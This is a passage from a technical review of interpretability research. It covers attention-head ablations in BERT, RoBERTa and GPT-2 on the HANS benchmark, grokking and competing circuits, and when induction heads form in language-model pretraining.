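| Prepositional phrase | 73.5% | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| "If" clause | 33.0% | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Clause after "believed" | 33.4% | 40.9 | 28.7 |

On "if" clauses, the joint drop is clearly smaller than the sum of the single drops. The last row can't show superadditivity in percentage points, because its single drops add up to more than the 33.4 points that BERT could lose.

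Measuring accuracy p in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoids this problem because log-odds have no lower limit. On this scale, the joint damage is about 24% greater than the sum for swapped pairs and 18% greater for prepositional phrases. It is about 36% smaller than the sum for "if" clauses and roughly equal to it for clauses after "believed". The claim therefore holds for the two lexical-overlap cases but not for the two constituent cases.

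Bhaskar and colleagues take superadditivity as a sign that heads outside the core rely on the core. But superadditivity would also arise if the three heads compensate for one another, regardless of what the rest of the model does. Two other results support their conclusion better. Subnetworks that contain all nine heads still fail on swapped pairs, and the full model fails on them without L4H0 and its two neighbours. So getting swapped pairs right requires both those early heads and something the subnetworks lack.

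The ablations don't show what that something else is. The average head outside the core changes accuracy on swapped pairs by half a point, but there are 135 such heads, so their drops add up to roughly 67 points. That total could come from one or two heads with large effects or from many with tiny ones. The ablations also don't show that the other components use L4H0's output. L4H0 could instead contribute its own evidence against entailment, which the model adds to theirs. Separating these possibilities would require cutting the connection between L4H0 and a particular later component while leaving both in place.

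### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but a different pretraining recipe, and it does much better on HANS. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 99.4% on swapped pairs and 83.1% on "if" clauses. The subnetworks found in twelve searches at 50% sparsity share 11 heads, all of which also appear in subnetworks from before the model generalised. L6H11 has the largest effect of these heads. It lowers accuracy on swapped pairs by 9.6 points and on prepositional phrases by 19.3. No single head has as much effect as BERT's L4H0, possibly because RoBERTa has more heads that can perform the same function.

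The effects are more widespread on clauses after "believed". Removing any one of seven of the 11 heads lowers accuracy by at least ten points, compared with 0.8 for the average head outside the core. L5H1, one of the other four, raises accuracy by 6.3 points on these clauses but lowers it by 7.6 on "if" clauses, so it is hard to classify as either heuristic or anti-heuristic.

The RoBERTa result is a weaker replication than it may seem. Even the worst of its subnetworks scored 42% to 52% on the four kinds of HANS pair, so these subnetworks had kept much of the model's ability to generalise. Only the subnetworks from early checkpoints connect RoBERTa's shared heads to a stage when the model followed the shortcut.

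GPT-2 reads text from left to right and barely generalised to HANS. Of the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored above 30% only on "if" clauses (47.4%). Twelve heads appear in all its subnetworks at 40% and 60% sparsity. Removing them one at a time raised accuracy on "if" clauses in six cases, by up to 10.2 points (L5H5), and lowered it in the other six, by up to 12.9 points (L1H0 and L4H9). The sparser subnetworks did better on "if" clauses than the denser ones (33.9% against 26.9% on average) and worse on pairs where the right answer is "entailment". In BERT, greater sparsity had the opposite effect.

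Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns heuristics for spotting both contradiction and entailment, and that its core contains both kinds. Their ablation figures allow a partial check because they cover pairs with "since" as well as "if". "Since the artist slept, the actor ran" entails that the artist slept, but the same sentence with "if" does not. For ten of the 12 heads, removal moved accuracy on "if" and "since" pairs in opposite directions, although many of the changes on "since" pairs were under two points. Removing L5H5 raised accuracy on "if" pairs by 10.2 points and lowered it on "since" pairs by 3.7. Removing L1H0 lowered accuracy on "if" pairs by 12.9 points and raised it on "since" pairs by 3.6.

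This suggests that the heads mostly affect how likely GPT-2 is to answer "entailment", and do less to help it distinguish "if" from "since". That is consistent with a mixture of entailment and contradiction heuristics. It is also a reason for caution about BERT's L8H11 and L10H10, since removing them may likewise have just made BERT answer "entailment" less often.

### An origin in pretraining

The five heads common to all the MNLI and QQP subnetworks are L2H3, L2H5, L4H0, L8H11 and L9H9. Ablating heads has similar effects on QQP and MNLI. Removing L4H0 lowers QQP accuracy only from 91.2% to 90.2%, but lowers accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP from 14.8% to 3.3%. Removing L2H5 has the second-largest effect on these non-paraphrases, a drop of 4.9 points.

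This strengthens the case that the shared heads come from pretraining. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads already detected word overlap in the pretrained BERT. They did not test this, although it would be easy to do so by examining the heads' attention and outputs before any fine-tuning.

*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) reports similar evidence from a separate experiment. The heads that mattered most after fine-tuning had attention patterns that were not specific to the task. In models trained on the task from scratch, the same heads had not developed those patterns, and only ablations in the first layer had drastic effects. The paper proposes that pretraining had formed these heads for general language modelling.

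BERT's heads may also come from pretraining, since detecting that a word occurs elsewhere in the text helps BERT fill in missing words, its pretraining task. If so, fine-tuning on MNLI would have given an existing feature a new use, first as evidence of entailment and later as an input to a better rule, rather than creating the heads as part of a shortcut.

### Are the shared heads general-purpose machinery?

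This raises the possibility that the nine heads have no special connection with heuristics and recur because BERT needs them for almost everything.

Evidence for such a reading comes from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, who looked for circuits in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, working out whom a sentence refers to, and science questions. For each example, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP layer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that they kept in at least half of 1,000 examples. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task, calculating

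specificity gap = drop on a task from removing its own circuit − average drop on that task from removing the other tasks' circuits

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance (EAP-IG) and 5.4 with another (RelP), so the circuits weren't specific to a task. Removing the circuit for science questions, for example, would typically damage addition about as much as removing addition's own circuit. The circuits still mattered, because for most tasks removing them did more harm than removing random components of the same types.

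In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 of about 700 components. Fourteen were MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads sends about three-quarters of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attends to whichever tokens the task depends on, such as the digits in addition or the names in a sentence. These heads have simple attention patterns and appear in every circuit, like the nine heads in BERT, but it would be strange to call them a heuristic for addition.

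Li and Subramani also suggest that heads may be too coarse a unit, because one head can carry several features. Two tasks that use different features of the same head will then appear to share a mechanism. When they looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons instead, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. But the important neurons varied so much between examples that a task's circuit typically covered only about 4% of those important for any single example. BERT's shortcut and its later rule could similarly depend on different features within L4H0.

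Which components appear to be shared also depends partly on the method researchers use to find them, and Bhaskar and colleagues used only one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had less in common than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

However, the general-purpose reading doesn't fit all the BERT results. Removing a general-purpose head should damage performance on ordinary MNLI pairs, but removing L4H0 lowers the score by only 0.4 points there, compared with 41.3 on swapped pairs. The head seems to matter mainly for close comparisons between sentences that share most of their words, in both MNLI and QQP. It could still be a general-purpose tool for comparing two pieces of text. Pruning a BERT model fine-tuned on single sentences, for example to judge whether a film review is positive, would show whether the same heads survive without a second sentence to compare.

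Components can also recur because they carry out the intended solution. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers extracted a separate circuit for each of five conditions, covering rare, common and intermediate tokens and a mixture weighted by frequency. Their circuits consist of connections between components, a finer level of detail than whole heads.

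The circuits looked quite different from one another, but the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. This common core contains many previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. Together these heads carry out the copying procedure the task requires, which works for both rare and common tokens. We therefore can't tell from a core's recurrence across circuits whether its computation is shallow.

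The connections that appeared in all five conditions did much worse, recovering 71% of the accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes through a model do the same job, each search may keep a different one, so the set common to all searches can miss an important component. Bhaskar and colleagues required a head to appear in all 24 subnetworks, so their nine heads may be only the least replaceable members of a larger group.

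The differences between the Pythia circuits were mostly unimportant. For example, connections found only for rare tokens improved accuracy on common tokens nearly as much as on rare ones. By contrast, BERT's subnetworks behave differently from one another on HANS.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying and spared the memorised answers, while removing the MLP layers above the first did the reverse. In these six models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

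BERT's core contains a weaker contrast of this kind. Removing L4H0 lowers accuracy on HANS but has little effect on MNLI, whereas removing L8H11 lowers MNLI accuracy by 2.3 points and, if anything, raises HANS accuracy. Because these effects differ so much, the two heads probably have different functions, even though every subnetwork contains both.

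## When do circuits compete, and when does one build on another?

The idea that separate circuits compete inside a network comes mainly from research on grokking. In small networks that grok, the early solution mostly memorises training examples, and there is good evidence that a separate circuit takes over from it. BERT need not follow the same pattern, because its early solution is a heuristic, which may compute things that a later rule can use. Circuits can also share computation while they compete. More recent experiments have found competing circuits with a step in common, and memorised answers that depend on a general solution.

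### Addition as rotation around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37). They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

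From the trained weights, they worked out the algorithm. The network treats each number as an angle, so adding a number means rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

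sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

and add up the results for several frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability.

This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. All five cosines therefore equal 1, and they sum to 5 if we weight them equally. For the candidate 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which sum to about −2. One frequency would not separate the candidates well, since at frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998.

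Ablations support this account. The sines and cosines of the key frequencies together correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations. Nanda and colleagues halved the loss by keeping only those directions. Removing them instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

Networks don't all learn modular addition exactly this way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies Fourier features, the sines and cosines described above, in two-layer networks without attention. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

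### How the circuit grows before test accuracy moves

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b, then defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss when all that is kept of the network's output is a constant and the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies. A low restricted loss means that the Fourier circuit can do the task without the rest of the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. If it is low, the network can fit the training data without the Fourier circuit, presumably by memorising. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should do it little harm.

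| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the loss on the training data stays low while excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to rely on the Fourier circuit even for examples it had already memorised. Test loss probably stays high because the memorising components still push the network towards wrong answers on unseen pairs. Test loss drops only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes those components. Kumon and Yanaka's translation models had a similar gap between what a subnetwork could do and what the whole network did.

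The measures require the final network's key frequencies, so they can show in retrospect that the circuit was growing, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when grokking would happen. The delay depends on the training set-up. With enough training data, test loss fell at the same time as training loss, and without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), their networks did not grok.

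### A small subnetwork takes over

The Fourier analysis separates two computations but does not directly show that they use different neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for separate subnetworks in a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, all either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to use 1,000 training examples to work out which three values matter.

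Merrill and colleagues removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The number that remained fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. In five training runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to give each of the 2³ combinations of the three relevant values its own neuron, and they found a variant that needs only six. They suspect that the networks learned something like these constructions.

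The weights also show one group of neurons displacing another. Until shortly before grokking, the neurons of the final subnetwork had about the same average weight norm (the overall size of their weights) as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly. The norm of the neurons most active during memorisation grew slightly and then shrank. After grokking, the small subnetwork reproduced the full network's test predictions by itself, while the remaining neurons reproduced them less well than before. This is what the replacement account predicts, although the network is far simpler than BERT, with no attention heads and only one hidden layer.

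### Why weight decay can favour the generalising circuit

A network that already has 100% training accuracy has no mistakes to correct, so something else must favour the second circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that it is efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit can produce for a given parameter norm. The network minimises

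prediction loss + (α/2) · (parameter norm)²

where α is the strength of weight decay. Larger logits make correct predictions more confident and lower the first term, but they usually require larger weights, which raise the second. If one circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other.

Competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit produces grokking only if the generalising circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, whose strengths were learned by gradient descent. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When they made the two equally fast to learn, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

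Efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A network that memorises must store more for each new example, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, answering all the training examples with a given confidence might take a squared parameter norm of 0.5 per example by memorising, or 600 in total with the rule.

| Training examples | Memorising | General rule | Favoured by weight decay |
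|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | General rule |

The critical dataset size is 600 / 0.5 = 1,200. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both solutions, so the critical size stays the same, although the change may affect how long the network takes to switch.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorised, and on large datasets to get networks that almost only generalised. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, while generalising networks did not.

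The theory also predicts that grokking should be reversible. A network trained on 3,000 examples in our table would learn the general rule, but further training on only 400 of them should bring back memorisation. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size. This is hard to explain if the network had simply settled on a better solution, since the second stage introduced no new examples.

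The two circuits may coexist near the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Their theory allows for this, because the less efficient circuit may keep a smaller share of the weights instead of disappearing.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends towards efficient solutions even without weight decay, but they did not test this.

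### How a heuristic core would look different

If BERT's heuristic and its later rule were related in the same way as these circuits, we would expect different results from those Bhaskar and colleagues report.

| | Competing circuits | Heuristic core |
|---|---|---|
| Components of the early and later solutions | Mostly separate | Early components also serve the later solution |
| Effective size when the network generalises | Falls | Rises |
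| Removing the early components afterwards | Does little harm, or helps | Damages generalisation |

The first two rows are hard to compare directly, and they disagree less than they seem to. Merrill and colleagues' count fell even when they computed it from training data alone. The nearest equivalent in BERT is effective size on MNLI, which stayed roughly flat while the figure for HANS rose. So on familiar data, one measure fell and the other changed little.

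The components also vary greatly in size. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has four attention heads and one MLP layer. During grokking, its computation changes from recalling memorised answers to using rotations, but a mask like Bhaskar and colleagues' would probably keep the MLP both before and after, and we might conclude that the two solutions share it.

One alternative is to compare subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activations. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports low-dimensional subspaces that recur across training runs and are necessary and sufficient for a task, while other details vary with the random seed and architecture. Comparing subspaces could help when two networks carry out the same computation with different neurons, or when a single head carries out different computations along different directions. For BERT, researchers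 could check whether the later rule reads the same directions from head L4H0 as the heuristic does.

The third row is the best test of the three. BERT's result favours sharing, since removing L4H0 roughly halves accuracy on swapped subjects and objects. In Merrill and colleagues' parity networks, by contrast, the neurons outside the final subnetwork are unnecessary after grokking.

### Memorised examples and heuristics are different rivals

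Some of this disagreement may arise because memorising takes more of the network's capacity with every new example, while a heuristic such as word overlap, like the intended rule, handles more examples of the usual kind with no extra capacity. More data of the same kind therefore favours the intended rule over the heuristic only through the exceptions, which the heuristic gets wrong.

To extend the invented numbers above, suppose that the overlap heuristic needs a squared norm of 100 and that memorising each exception adds 0.5. With MNLI's 261 exceptions, this solution needs about 230 in total. A separate general rule that needs 600 would have a smaller norm only with more than 1,000 exceptions, or about 1.5 million training pairs at MNLI's proportion. But a rule that reused the heuristic's components and added only 100, for a total of 200, would have a smaller norm with more than 200 exceptions.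 That corresponds to about 300,000 pairs, fewer than the 392,702 in MNLI.

These figures show that the efficiency argument can favour building on an earlier solution when that solution has parts worth reusing, but they don't measure how efficient BERT's circuits are. The argument may not apply very well to BERT, since Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned their model for only five passes through the data. The networks that grok had thousands, which gives weight decay much longer to move weight from one circuit to another.

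Memorising and using a heuristic can also be hard to separate. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition. Before it grokked, its test accuracy was already above chance, and matched the proportion of test pairs that appeared in the training set with their numbers swapped. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a, and could look up the swapped pair among its memorised answers. When they replaced addition with division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

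The swapping rule is correct, but it covers only some new examples, so it lies between memorisation and a full algorithm. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the memorising and generalising groups, because this gap makes the transition sharp. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with widely varying efficiencies and learning speeds. Natural language inference is probably such a task, because BERT could learn to handle swapped subjects and objects long before it learned anything reliable about "if" clauses.

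### Memorisation that reuses a general solution

However, the type of rival does not fully explain whether circuits compete, because memorisation can also share a circuit with generalisation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network could learn these examples only by memorising them.

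The network first learned to add. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. It eventually memorised nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then applied the network's output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer ranked highest after each layer. On mislabelled examples, the network was still computing the correct sum and then overriding it. One layer before the end, the correct first digit ranked highest for about half of these examples, and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

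This could mean only that the two computations run side by side, but a second task gives better evidence that memorisation depends on the general solution. An eight-layer transformer learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, it had to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then find that Drew has a crush on Helen. It could memorise a wrong answer to the whole question without identifying Drew.

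Du and colleagues removed the linearly detectable information about the mentor, the person in the middle, from the network's activations. This did the most damage to correct answers on new questions, but it also substantially reduced the probability of the memorised wrong answers, so those must have depended partly on identifying the mentor. They also found that the memorisation circuit often contained the generalisation circuit. This overlap is weaker evidence, at least for addition, where the memorisation circuit has so many connections that it would include much of almost any other circuit.

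In the addition network, memorisation seems to consist of small exceptions to how neurons already behaved. The neuron that mattered most for memorising 3536 + 4028 = 6108 had its activation on that sum fall from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Its response to other sums became noisier but kept the same general pattern. When Du and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with those from an earlier checkpoint, the network lost much of its ability to produce the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

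The order of learning may explain why this differs from grokking. Since 95% of the labels were correct, the network had a working addition circuit before it memorised the exceptions, and that circuit's computations were useful for recognising them. In modular addition, memorisation comes first, and a table of stored answers probably contains nothing the rotation algorithm can use. This suggests that a later circuit builds on an earlier one when it can use an intermediate result that the earlier one computes. Matching repeated words in BERT could be such a result.

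This may not apply to BERT for two reasons. First, Du and colleagues distinguish memorised label noise, which often does little harm on new examples, from spurious correlations, which can cause large losses out of distribution. Second, their networks were small and trained from scratch. They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture from scratch on the same additions, and it too computed the correct answer first and overrode it in later layers, but they did not study a pretrained model.

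### When a circuit shrinks without being replaced

A fall in effective size doesn't have to mean that one strategy has displaced another. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, or nodes, in a graph. They trained it to find the shortest distance from a source to nearby nodes. The correct method is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance:

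new distance = smallest of (neighbour's distance + length of the connection to it)

The training graphs had at most six nodes and the test graphs up to 200. The network generalised after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it fitted the training data. He and colleagues then searched the network's 18,240 connections between neurons for the circuit that let it generalise.

| Epoch | Connections in the circuit found | Test error of that circuit |
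|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.057 |
| 3,000 and later | 10 | 0.055 at the end of training |

The ten final connections did not work well by themselves until about epoch 3,000, so before then they were not a complete circuit competing with another one. He and colleagues conclude that the computation initially needed the extra connections, and that an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights towards zero, gradually concentrated it in fewer connections. They contrast this with cases where training removes an early heuristic. Their search may have missed a smaller circuit at epoch 1,000, but they saw a similar delay with other random seeds.

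The network probably had no separate heuristic to discard here, so this experiment doesn't show how a heuristic becomes a general rule. But it does mean we can't infer competition from falling size alone. We also need to know whether the removed components were computing something different, which Nanda and colleagues could establish by removing the key frequencies.

The same study also includes a shortcut that builds on a correct algorithm. He and colleagues trained another network both to find shortest distances and to say whether each node can be reached from the source. For the second task, the network reused its internal measure of distance, multiplying it by a negative number and adding a constant, so that distant nodes counted as unreachable. It did this with an 11-connection circuit that was almost identical to the one for distance. The full network's test accuracy was 100%, even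 though the test graphs were much larger than the training graphs, but the shortcut would presumably fail for a reachable node that was far enough away. We therefore can't tell from shared components which of two solutions depends on the other.

### A race between circuits with a shared first step

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences drawn from Markov chains, processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They chose K chains before training, each with ten possible states, and varied K to change how many different rules the training data contained.

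The network can generalise by estimating the transition probabilities from the current sequence, which also works for chains it was not trained on. Or it can memorise the K training chains, work out which one produced the sequence and use the stored probabilities. Memorising works on new sequences from the same chains, because the network stores the chains' probabilities rather than the sequences. It needs less of a sequence than generalising does to make good predictions, but it fails on unfamiliar chains.

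At first the network used only how often each state had appeared, ignoring order. Its next step depended on K, the number of chains in the training data. Below a first threshold, it memorised the chains. Above that threshold, it abruptly switched to estimating transitions from the sequence, and this took about the same time whatever the value of K. Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between the memorising and generalising subcircuits. The outcome presumably depends on how long memorisation takes, which increases with K.

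A network that generalises first can still memorise later. This happened between the first threshold and a second, higher one. Above the second, the network kept generalising, apparently because it could not reliably store and retrieve so many chains. Varma and colleagues' account of efficiency does not explain the intermediate cases well. In modular addition, both solutions can fit the training data perfectly, so which one prevails can depend on the size of their weights. Here, memorising predicts the training sequences better, so training can favour it even after the network has learned to generalise.

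In both circuits, the first attention layer nevertheless attends to the previous state, which the network needs to represent transitions. In the second layer, the generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them, as an induction head does, while the memorising circuit averages over much of the sequence to identify the chain. The first layer may not pass on the same information in both cases, even though its attention is similar. If it does, ablating that layer would damage whichever circuit the network was using, and a researcher who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that the generalising circuit builds on the memorising one, when the two actually compete.

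## Which attention heads appear first in training?

In Gibson and colleagues' small transformers, the first attention layer attended to the previous state, and in the networks that generalised, the second layer worked like an induction head. Language models also form previous-token heads and induction heads, usually within the first 2% of pretraining. In the models that researchers have checked, the two kinds appear so close together that the saved checkpoints don't clearly show which formed first, though we would expect previous-token heads to, because induction heads rely on them. Heads that represent the task set by a prompt develop much later.

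### How an induction head completes a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes an induction head as the second half of a two-head circuit that completes the pattern A B … A with B. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs", and each word is a single token, the circuit predicts "Dursley" as the next token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1. It adds to the residual stream at position 2 the information that the token before "Dursley" was "Mrs".
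2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 looks for a position whose preceding token was "Mrs", and so attends to position 2.
3. It copies "Dursley" from position 2 to position 9, which makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

Step 2 is impossible without step 1. A head's attention from position i to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

score = qᵢ · kⱼ

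In the first layer, the key at position 2 contains information about "Dursley" but not about the word before it. A head at position 9 could still match the two occurrences of "Mrs", but it would then attend to position 1, which in a left-to-right model contains no information about the next word. Induction heads therefore need an earlier attention layer, so one-layer models never form them.

Olsson and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing information in another way. They changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the preceding one's:

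new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which they had barely been able to do before. Models with two or more layers made the same improvement earlier in training than usual. This suggests that induction heads normally have to wait for the previous-token step, and it is better evidence of dependence than the order in which heads appear.

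### An abrupt change early in pretraining

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as

loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The difference in loss between tokens near the beginning of the text and tokens late in it was below 0.15 nats until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is only 1–2% of training for the larger models. The change made a visible bump in the training loss and didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay.

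The strength of the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement depends on the size of the model. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models and found that nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also have MLP layers, removing heads showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it.

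"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its large models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the main evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Something else that forms in the same window could cause part of the improvement. Most of the models also saw the same tokens in the same order, so the shared timing is weaker evidence than it would be from independent runs. Even if induction heads cause the initial jump, a different mechanism could take over later while the measure of in-context learning stays at 0.4.

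In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed while training a small transformer. They found that three interacting subcircuits together produce the abrupt improvement seen as induction heads form. Performance can therefore improve abruptly even when the parts behind it develop gradually, if those parts are of little use until all of them work.

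### How regular is the timing?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token attention during training in 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it, using English stories as input. At every size, the share for the strongest head began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

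The curves for models of the same size trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. These correlations are high partly because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so we don't know how many of them supply information to induction heads.

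For induction heads, timing seems to depend mainly on how much text the model sees per update. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters while varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). They took the model's best head on a test of induction attention and recorded when its score began to climb. They fitted a formula to these models and six from the Pythia family:

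tokens seen ≈ 573,000 × B⁰·⁶³ × C⁰·³⁸

The predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The Pythia models all use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390, for each of them.

That is earlier than Trott's date for previous-token heads, although the mechanism requires previous-token heads to come first. The two dates are not really comparable, however, because one comes from a formula for the beginning of the rise and the other from checkpoints that are hundreds of steps apart in this part of training. An induction head could also begin to work while the previous-token head is still weak. The evidence for the expected order is therefore how the circuit works and the experiment with mixed keys, not the observed dates.

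Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two models trained on much more text. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as it gave a baseline of other positions. The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had trained on at the first checkpoint where it met each criterion.

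| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| At least half of all heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

OLMo's figure of 117 billion tokens does not contradict the circuit described above, because the criterion requires 30 previous-token heads, and an induction head may need only one. The checkpoints are also too sparse to date the first induction heads precisely. OLMoE's earliest published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. For Pythia 1B, Xu's main series skips from 1 billion to 6 billion tokens, but in a separate check at 2 billion, a head gave the right token 125 times the baseline attention.

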